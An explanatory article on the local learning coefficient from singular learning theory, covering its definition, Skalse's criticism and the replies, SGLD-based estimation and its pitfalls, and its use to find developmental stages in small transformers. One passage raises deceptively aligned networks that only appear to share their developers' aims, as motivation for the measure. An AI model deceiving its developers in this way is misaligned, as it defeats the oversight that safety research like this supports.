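# The local learning coefficient as a measure of neural network complexity

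## What the local learning coefficient is, and the dispute over calling it complexity

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is a number that describes how much room the parameters of a trained neural network have to change before its predictions get worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded and has developed with his students for more than two decades. Since 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has used the LLC to compare networks and to follow them through training, because they think it measures how complex a network is. Critics accept the mathematics but dispute that the LLC measures complexity.

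A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which here is the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the data. This is low when the network gives high probability to what actually occurs. The loss forms a landscape over all possible parameter settings, and a trained network sits at or near the bottom of one of its basins.

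Many parameter settings can produce the same function. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow Watanabe in calling a statistical model regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. The Fisher information is a matrix that describes how steeply predictions change in each parameter direction, and it is positive definite when no direction leaves the predictions unchanged to second order. Models that fail either condition, including neural networks, are singular.

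The general term for this slack is degeneracy, which means that the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a parabola along some directions in parameter space. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne and one of the main developers of the coefficient, explained why degeneracy matters in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The rescaling of ReLU weights is an uninteresting kind of degeneracy because it is possible almost everywhere in parameter space. The interesting kinds differ from one region to another and reflect different ways of solving the same task.

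### From parameter count to volume scaling

In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden consider how to tell whether two networks that behave alike on a set of tests will also behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, or whether one of them is deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' aims. Comparing parameters directly doesn't help, because very different settings can give the same function and similar settings can give different ones. Comparing outputs would take an astronomical number of inputs. Hoogland and van Wingerden therefore look for an invariant, similar to the numbers mathematicians assign to shapes. Two networks with different values differ in kind, but matching values don't show that two networks are of the same kind.

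The number of parameters, which classical statistics uses to measure complexity, is misleading for neural networks. Lau and colleagues point to pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights, and distillation, in which they train a small network to imitate a large one. The success of both suggests that the information in a trained network is only loosely related to its parameter count.

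A better candidate is the volume of the basin. For a minimum w\* of the loss and a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of parameters near w\* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. A broad basin is simple in the sense that it takes few bits to locate, since picking out a region that fills a fraction p of the space takes −log₂ p bits. But nobody can compute this volume for a real network. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the true loss, averaged over all possible data, can only be estimated from a finite sample. The volume also depends on ε, which is arbitrary.

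The usual shortcut is to measure flatness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. This approximates the basin as a paraboloid with the same curvatures, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, where d is the number of parameters. In a singular model some curvatures, often most of them, are zero, so the determinant is zero and the predicted volume is infinite. Practitioners commonly add a small constant to the zero curvatures, which makes the predicted volume finite but dependent on the constant. Hoogland and van Wingerden object that where the second-order terms vanish, the higher-order terms determine the volume, and the Hessian contains no information about them.

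What survives is the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Watanabe's theory shows that for small ε

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

multiplied in some models by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and it is local when the volume counts only parameters near one chosen minimum. In a regular model every basin is a paraboloid and λ = d/2, so the classical parameter count comes back as a special case. In a singular model λ can be much smaller, and can differ between minima of the same network. Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on it. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of variables, so that rewriting a network in other coordinates does not alter its score.

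Murfet's simplest illustration on AXRP uses sums of squares. If a model has ten parameters and the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the parameters appear in the sum, the other two can change without affecting the loss, and λ is 4. Counting free directions is enough to find λ in this example, but not in general.

### Two worked examples

Lau and colleagues compare two losses, each with two parameters and its minimum at the origin. For w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, which matches the formula d/2.

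The other loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. Each parameter ranges from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), this holds for every value of w₁. As |w₂| increases beyond ε^(1/4), the range of w₁ narrows. The total area where the loss is below ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

Hoogland and van Wingerden compare this loss with w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/2. The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix for both, so every second-derivative measure gives them the same score, even though their basins scale quite differently.

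Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. This leaves half of the disc and 2^(−1/4), or about 84 per cent, of the region for w₁²w₂⁴. After ten halvings, the disc has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original area, while the other region still has about 18 per cent. Someone who knows that the parameters lie in the region before a halving needs −log₂(2^(−λ)) = λ more bits to place them in the smaller region after it. Each halving therefore takes one bit for the disc, a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴, and 500,000 bits for a regular model with a million parameters. A solution with a low λ is simple in the precise sense that few extra bits are needed to specify its parameters each time the tolerance is halved.

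### How data shifts the balance

The coefficient matters for learning because of its place in a formula about Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and reweights it according to how well each setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For a region around a minimum with loss L, after n data points,

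F ≈ nL + λ log n,

up to terms that grow more slowly. The first part rewards accuracy. The second has a simple origin. With n data points the weight of a setting drops off sharply once its loss exceeds the minimum by more than about 1/n, so the data in effect set the tolerance at ε = 1/n. The surviving volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

For example, suppose a network has a simple solution with loss 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more accurate but more complex one with loss 0.45 and λ = 40.

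| Data points n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569.1 | 726.3 | simple |
| 5,000 | 2,585.2 | 2,590.7 | simple |
| 5,250 | 2,710.7 | 2,705.1 | complex |
| 10,000 | 5,092.1 | 4,868.4 | complex |

The accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so the accurate solution eventually becomes more probable as data is added. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy, and a gap of 5.5 means odds of about 250 to 1. Between 5,000 and 5,250 data points, the odds go from 250 to 1 for the simple solution to 250 to 1 against it. Singular learning theorists call this kind of jump a phase transition. Whether anything similar happens in ordinary training is a separate, empirical question.

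λ also appears in a theorem about generalisation, meaning performance on data the learner has not seen. The expected error of Bayesian predictions exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n. Work from 2026 still rests on these two results. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, use them to interpret grokking, the abrupt change from memorising to generalising that some networks undergo after long training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, prove a version for reinforcement learning, with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in the place of loss.

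### Skalse's objection

FAR.AI, a research organisation, summarises the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* as using the theory to explain why neural networks generalise: networks prefer solutions with low λ, low λ means simple, and simple functions generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) disputed the second step, that low λ means simple.

A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images. The same network can also fit those training images together with randomly labelled test images, so it can express functions that match the training data and fail everywhere else. Something in the learning process steers it away from those functions. Skalse distinguishes the space of parameters, the space of functions, and the map that assigns a function to each parameter setting. The local learning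 coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is in parameter space. Whether a roomy region holds an intuitively simple function depends entirely on the map, and one can build a map that puts the complicated functions in the roomy regions.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant function is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the parameters around it can vary in more ways without changing the function.

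The example does not quite work as stated. Skalse gives no values for λ, and they turn out to be equal for 1 and x⁴. If each function in turn is the truth, and the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors. Each error contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its coefficient is one parameter or a product of five, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The extra freedom around x⁴ affects only the logarithmic factor, which favours x⁴ much more weakly than a difference in λ would.

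In the model f(x) = a³ + bx, for example, a sloping line counts as simpler than a constant by this measure. Around the constant function 1, where a = 1 and b = 0, the loss rises quadratically in both parameters, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Around the function x, where a = 0 and b = 1, the loss still rises quadratically in b but only as the sixth power of a, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. All of the theory's theorems apply to this model.

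Skalse concludes that the generalisation theorem is "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". It guarantees good performance relative to the assumptions built into the learner, so it is informative only to someone who already believes those assumptions suit the world. Skalse's own explanation is that the map from parameters to functions in neural networks is strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that training resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data. Skalse argues that once one assumes this, the machinery of singular learning theory is unnecessary.

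### The replies

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by Skalse's charge that the theory "abstracts away from" the prior and the parameter-function map, since λ is calculated from both, together with the true distribution of the data. Foré is right about the definition, but the complaint holds in a different form, because the theorems are true for every map and so cannot by themselves show what is special about the maps that neural networks have. Foré also insisted that λ/n is a satisfying answer to a question about generalisation, though perhaps not the one deep learning researchers are asking.

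Murfet replied in the discussion under Skalse's post by separating two notions of complexity. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which depends only on the function (up to the choice of programming language). λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a particular model. Murfet readily granted that in some models a solution resembling x² could be easier to refine than one resembling zero.

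Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, when classical formulas penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to settling this, because the penalty it derives is λ, which may be far below d/2. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory has no deep answer to this, though it does reduce the question to why λ and a related quantity, the singular fluctuation, are low for these networks on that data. Skalse accepted this as a statement of the criticism ("I could not have described it better myself") and added a note to the post directing readers to the exchange. Murfet accepted that some writing about the theory had led people to believe it had solved more than it has.

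Other commenters defended the link between low λ and simplicity, at least for real networks. One called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas a neural network gains extra symmetries when it computes something simple. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the joint between them can move along it without changing the function. This freedom exists only because the function has one bend fewer than it could have. Another commenter made a similar argument about width. If a network three units wide generated the data, a network four units wide has a spare unit, which creates degeneracy.

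Skalse conceded that the example is pathological and that low λ "almost certainly" goes with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining objection is that this correlation is an additional fact about networks that someone has to establish. That seems correct, but it also applies to Skalse's alternative. One commenter argued that any map with a short description is biased against complicated functions, even the map for fitting polynomials, which often generalises badly. So Skalse's account doesn't explain why neural networks have a better bias than other models either.

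### Gradient descent and finite data

People train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not Bayesian updating. SGD follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data and ends at a single parameter setting. The theorems about λ describe a Bayesian posterior, and those about generalisation describe the prediction averaged over that posterior. Murfet said on AXRP that nobody has systematically addressed the gap between these results and the test error of one trained network, and that he did not expect a solution soon.

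Though he is the critic, Skalse thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference doesn't matter much, while Murfet, the defender, thinks the gap is larger. Murfet sees the theory's practical use at present as generating predictions that experiments can check. For example, training may reach a point where it could move to either of two nearby solutions, one with a lower λ but a slightly higher loss. The free energy formula predicts which one Bayesian sampling would favor, and an experiment can test whether SGD ends up there too.

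The other shared reservation is that the formulas hold in the limit of infinite data. Skalse considers that limit uninteresting, because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation there for any well-behaved learner. Murfet replied that the amount of data the formulas need is an empirical question, and that they had worked with surprisingly little in small models.

Later critics have focused more on this point than on Skalse's. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit, whereas real networks have so many parameters that they may never get close to that limit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* analyses a network of 256 parameters whose task is to output zero. It argues that with any realistic amount of data, the measured coefficient reflects how many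 fine components of the function the data can resolve, and that the value set by the singularity would appear only at dataset sizes roughly exponential in the size of the model. Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne, has disputed this kind of reasoning on the grounds that in some two-layer networks λ does not grow with width, and the amount of data required to reach the limit need not grow either.

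Even these critics want to keep the measurements. *Learning zero* treats the estimated coefficient as a well-grounded measure of effective degeneracy at a given amount of data, whatever the underlying geometry. Murfet made a similar point on the AXRP podcast, saying that the coefficient has a sensible meaning in terms of how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights, and that this meaning does not depend on a proof that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference.

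## How it is estimated, and how the estimates compare with known answers

The only general way to calculate λ exactly is a procedure from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which is impractical for nearly all neural networks. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how far the loss rises. Unlike λ, the estimate λ̂ (lambda-hat) depends on how they set up the sampling.

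### From the free energy to a sampling procedure

Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, and rearrange it:

λ ≈ (F − nL(w\*)) / log n.

The loss at the trained parameters w\* is easy to compute, but F is harder to compute because it requires adding up the weight of every parameter setting in a neighbourhood of w\*, in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

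Lau and colleagues replace the edge of this neighbourhood with a Gaussian pull towards w\*. This gives the localized posterior, a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The parameter γ sets the strength of the pull. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and equals 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. Statisticians previously estimated the coefficient for the whole parameter space. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that this is far harder in a large model, because the sampler must first find the global minima.

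The remaining trick avoids the sum altogether. Watanabe proved in 2013 that at β = 1/log n, the average total loss of the samples matches the free energy in its leading terms. A short calculation shows why. If the volume of parameters within ε of the minimum loss grows as ε^λ, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior weights it by exp(−nβε). Under these two factors the mean excess loss is λ/(nβ), so the average total loss is nL(w\*) + λ/β. This equals the free energy when β = 1/log n. The estimator is therefore

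λ̂ = nβ × (mean sampled loss − loss at w\*), with β = 1/log n.

With 10,000 data points, log n is 9.21 and nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled losses average 0.05 above the loss at w\*, λ̂ is about 54, which is the coefficient of a regular model with about 109 parameters. Because the difference in loss is multiplied by nβ, an error of 0.001 in either the average sampled loss or the loss at w\* moves the estimate by about 1.

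The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

Δw = (η/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and a small random batch of data supplies the gradient ∇L. The gradient pushes the parameters back whenever they climb a steep wall, while the noise lets them drift along directions where the loss hardly changes. The chain of samples starts at w\*. Researchers discard its early part, called the burn-in, while the loss is still climbing, and average the losses over the rest. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

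Theory does not fully justify this procedure, because Watanabe's theorem concerns a bounded region and a Gaussian pull has no boundary. Lau and colleagues show that the procedure estimates the free energy under the Gaussian pull, but they only conjecture that the coefficient in that free energy is λ. The evidence for the estimator therefore comes largely from tests.

### Calibration on deep linear networks

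A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, yet its loss landscape is highly degenerate. The smallest example is y = abx. When the correct output is zero, the loss is proportional to a²b² and λ is 1/2, whereas a nondegenerate model with two parameters would have a λ of 1. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any depth and width, so these networks are the most realistic models with known answers.

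Lau and colleagues used the formula in the revised version of their 2023 paper, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, with up to 40 hidden layers. Most classes had about a hundred networks, and the largest had 54. For each network they generated a dataset of 100,000 or a million examples, ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and kept only the last tenth of the samples.

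The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the exact solution and at parameters found by SGD. The second result matters in practice because in that case the same data are used to find the minimum and to estimate the learning coefficient there.

The test conditions were still favourable. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size class, using a step size 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. Some chains diverged numerically and gave no estimate. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the global minima, but the experiment estimated the coefficient at a randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues did not expect the coefficient to differ much between minima, but had no proof. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the formula therefore gives a lower bound on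 the true value, so an estimate that matched it could in principle have been too low.

### ResNet18, where nobody knows the answer

For ordinary networks there is no formula to check against. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and estimated the coefficient at regular intervals, repeating each run with five random seeds. The learning rate, which scales the training steps, ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, and the batch size from 16 to 1,024 images. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, ranged from 0 to 0.9.

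Higher learning rates, smaller batches, more momentum and a stronger penalty on large weights all went with a lower λ̂ and higher accuracy on test images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have been used to distinguish them. Practitioners already believed that these settings push networks towards simpler solutions, so this is the pattern one would hope for from a measure of complexity.

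Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values mean little here. Within each comparison they used the same sampler settings for every network, so a difference in λ̂ reflects a difference between the networks only if the sampler's error is about the same for all of them. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because when they used shared settings on linear networks, a measure of numerical error varied considerably from one network to another, even within a size class. They also removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, though these were too rare to change the curves.

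Another experiment tested a prediction about entropy-SGD, a training method that minimises the local free energy instead of the loss and so should find solutions with a lower coefficient than SGD does. Across 80 runs of each method on a network of 1.9 million parameters trained to read handwritten digits, the estimates were lower for entropy-SGD. Estimates for both methods were around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the parameter count. But entropy-SGD optimises nearly the same quantity that the estimator measures, so this result is less informative than a failure would have been.

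### Five samplers compared

Existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume that the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to distance, or a similar condition. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption. With N layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more layers the gradient grows at least as the cube of the distance. Other researchers had already proved that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges under such growth. It diverges because the steps overshoot. With the loss w⁴ and gradient steps of size 0.01, for example, a step from w = 10 lands at −30, and the next lands at 1,050. The gradient probably grows similarly fast in other degenerate models.

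These results are about sampling the whole parameter space. A chain that stays near w\* may never reach the regions where the steps explode, but no one has yet proved when it will stay there or how well it will sample if it does. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore built a benchmark. They used deep linear networks again, this time choosing parameters whose own local coefficient they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions, where Aoyagi's formula is exact. Others were more typical solutions, for which the calculation is feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

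They compared plain SGLD with four related samplers. Two of these, SGHMC and SGNHT, add a form of momentum. The other two, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt the step size for each parameter. RMSProp does this by keeping a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and taking smaller steps where gradients are larger. An earlier experiment by Lau and colleagues showed why this might help. When they rescaled the layers of a ReLU network without changing its function, plain SGLD needed impractically small steps. With suitable step sizes set by hand for each layer, λ̂ stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling.

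At the most degenerate solutions, all five samplers could reach an average error of zero at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less, most clearly in networks of a million parameters or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, while AdamSGLD's deteriorate gradually. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that RMSPropSGLD did better than plain SGLD on linear networks with known coefficients.

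The ranking was different for less degenerate solutions, where RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated λ and plain SGLD was accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain the overestimates. Across both kinds of solution in these small networks, the two momentum samplers did best. The result favoring RMSPropSGLD therefore holds for highly degenerate solutions in large linear networks. Nobody knows whether it also holds for typical solutions in networks of that size, because nobody can compute the true values of λ for them.

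### What the settings do to the estimate

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out in the time available and λ̂ is too low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, the estimate stays near zero. If the step size is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate or makes it unusable. Lau and colleagues recommend calculating the acceptance probability from a related algorithm that accepts or rejects each step, and suggest aiming for 0.90 to 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too large, although their written instructions swap the corrections for values that are too low and too high. Chains that are too short also give low estimates, and even a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can indicate a serious underestimate.

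The pull γ is harder to choose because it changes what the estimator measures. Take a direction in which the loss is a parabola with curvature h. In the theory it contributes 1/2 to λ, however small h is. Under the localized posterior its contribution is

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

A direction with nβh much larger than γ counts almost fully, one with nβh equal to γ counts half as much, and a much flatter one hardly counts. In effect, γ sets the curvature below which a direction is treated as flat. If a network's curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold change in γ should shift the estimate by about the same amount. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* reports this kind of dependence. For the same trained model, λ̂ changed linearly with the logarithm of γ.

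Recent work also treats the temperature as adjustable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which studies language models, lists n, β and γ as settings to choose. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 in one set of measurements. No dataset size gives this value under the rule β = 1/log n, because n/log n is never below 2.72. The estimator can still return λ at such a setting if the volume law holds, but a small nβ allows large increases in loss, and the law has been proved only for small ones.

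### Negative estimates

A volume cannot grow as a negative power of the tolerance, so a negative λ̂ shows that the estimation has gone wrong. It appears whenever the samples have a lower average loss than w\*, sometimes because the chain has moved into a basin with lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) deals with this by running ten chains for each solution, discarding any in which more than 5 per cent of the samples have a lower loss than the starting point, and choosing the step size by hand so that most chains are kept. A stronger pull toward w\* or shorter chains would also help, but the chains would explore less.

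The other cause is that w\* was never a minimum, which is the normal situation in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, worked out what happens on a plain slope with no curvature at all. The samples slide downhill until the pull balances the gradient g, and the estimator returns

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖² / γ.

With 10,000 data points and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 contributes about −118 to λ̂, more than enough to cancel the 54 in the earlier example. This contribution depends on γ, so at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before training has finished, λ̂ partly measures the gradient and the sampler's settings.

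In 2019, Toru Imai proposed estimating λ from the variance of the sampled losses, which doesn't require the loss at w\*. Under the same volume law, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives an estimate of λ. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, tested Imai's method on a small statistical model, a mixture of two Poisson distributions, whose true coefficient is 0.75. With 750 data points, it averaged 0.754. Their own method, which subtracts the loss of the averaged Bayesian prediction, averaged 0.758, and its estimates had a quarter of the variance.

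In a neural network, however, the sampled losses also vary because each comes from a different small batch of data. Cai's method evaluates the loss on many batches at the same parameters, estimates this noise and subtracts it. Cai applied it to five small networks learning to read handwritten digits, alongside the standard estimator with three choices of reference loss. The averages over the five networks were:

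| Measure | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, minus loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss, minus lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss, minus lowest sampled loss at the end of training | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, noise removed | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The standard estimate, in the first row, stayed negative for the first eight epochs (passes through the training data). At epoch 40, evaluation noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The noise later declined, which hid a rise in the corrected variance. This rise appeared in all five networks.

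But the variance does not remove the effect of a slope. On Cai's plain slope, it gives the same number as the standard estimator with the sign reversed, so an impossible negative value becomes a plausible positive one. It also depends heavily on the pull. When Cai widened the sampled region eightfold, the corrected value at epoch 40 rose from 65 to 840. Cai therefore presents the method as a diagnostic at a stated scale and does not claim it measures λ during training.

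### Does the order survive?

Hoogland and van Wingerden anticipated many of these problems in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. They told readers to expect tedious tuning and estimates that were negative, infinite or strangely high, and called the method "a research tool, not a plug-and-play observable printing press". They cared less about getting an unbiased value than a correct ordering, in which a network with a higher λ also gets a higher λ̂. When asked about saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions, they said the estimates often seemed sensible there but the theory did not yet account for this.

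The benchmark partly supports this defence. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates ranked two linear networks correctly. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers did well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also began to rank networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Someone who only wants to compare finished networks can therefore tolerate a good deal of bias.

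Comparisons during training are less reliable. Between epochs 40 and 100, two of Cai's five measures rise and three fall, so they disagree about whether the networks became more or less complex. There is no true value to check them against, and a bias that changes as the slope flattens can reverse the order of the estimates as well as shift their values.

Tests on linear networks also leave out an important kind of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, λ is always half the codimension of the set of best solutions, meaning half the number of dimensions the set lacks. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that in general this is only an upper bound. For the earlier example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the best solutions form two lines in a plane, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4 because the loss rises more slowly away from one of the lines. An estimator that missed this flatness could pass every test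 on linear networks and still be wrong by a factor of two here.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence mostly concerns whether the estimates are consistent. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD with small batches agreed with a slower, more exact sampler that used all the data, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that SGLD's shortcuts do little harm on that network, though both samplers could share an error. In a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSPropSGLD gave steadier estimates over training than plain SGLD, which could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without warning.

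Researchers working on such models have to tune the sampler by inspecting its chains. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes searching over step size, nβ and γ until one combination gave healthy sampling at every selected checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of that procedure to future work.

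## Following the coefficient through training

Most people who estimate the LLC want to compare a network with earlier versions of itself. They save checkpoints throughout a training run, estimate λ̂ at each one, and look for stretches in which it rises, falls or levels off. Then they examine the network to find what changed during each stretch. They call this developmental interpretability, by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it grew from an embryo.

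In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the agenda with AI safety in mind. They argued that checking a model's inputs and outputs is not enough to show that it is safe, and that understanding its internal computation is also necessary. The loss averages over all the data, so a change in that computation that matters for safety may barely affect it. If such changes showed up in the LLC, developers would know when to examine the model more closely. In the best case, they could stop training before the model acquired dangerous capabilities or values.

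The plan works best if important structures form abruptly. When Hoogland and van Wingerden argued for the coefficient in 2023, one commenter doubted this and suggested that in grokking, the part of the network that generalises seems to strengthen gradually, so there may be no definite moment at which a capability appears. Hoogland and van Wingerden replied that they did not expect every dangerous capability to appear abruptly, but that the ones that did would be the hardest to anticipate. They added that a component can strengthen steadily while its effect on the whole computation does not. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, went further in a comment on the agenda. He argued that anyone watching can extrapolate where the model is heading between transitions, so the transitions are exactly the points that matter for safety. The agenda also listed other ways the plan could fail. Transitions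 might happen too often for anyone to sort through them, for example, or each might involve most of the network.

Hoogland, van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel founded the research organisation Timaeus in 2023 to pursue this work, following Murfet's research agenda. In 2026 Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to start Resolution, a larger non-profit first called Sequent. Resolution is pursuing singular learning theory as one of several approaches that might help with alignment.

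The theory describes transitions in Bayesian learning, not in training, but Murfet explained how the two connect in the discussion of Timaeus's launch. If training moves from one solution to another with a lower loss and a higher λ, the free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner would make the same switch once it had enough data. Estimates of λ before and after a drop in loss are therefore evidence about whether a Bayesian transition underlies the drop.

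The best-studied case is a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. It learns in discrete steps. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* analyses the version with two hidden dimensions, where the weights can settle into regular polygons. Both SGD and Bayesian learning moved from solutions with high loss and low λ to solutions with low loss and high λ.

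### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar stages in two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters, which learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It had two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input listed pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the network had to predict the next y. The rule changed with each input, so the network had to infer it from the examples.

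To find stages, the researchers smoothed the curve of λ̂, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and drew a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The idea comes from the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior concentrates around one solution for a while before moving to another, so a plateau marks a pause between two changes. A program can find the boundaries without human judgement, but the result depends on settings that someone must choose first, including the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "nearly zero".

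The method gave five stages for each model. Hoogland and colleagues then measured how the models' behaviour and internal structure had changed in each. They found no significant change in the fifth stage of either model. The other stages were:

| Stage | Training steps | λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | rises | Model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
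| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | rises | Model learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Some heads start to attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | rises | Model predicts zero, whatever the examples |
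| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | rises | Model learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | falls | Model gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final layers shrink to zero |
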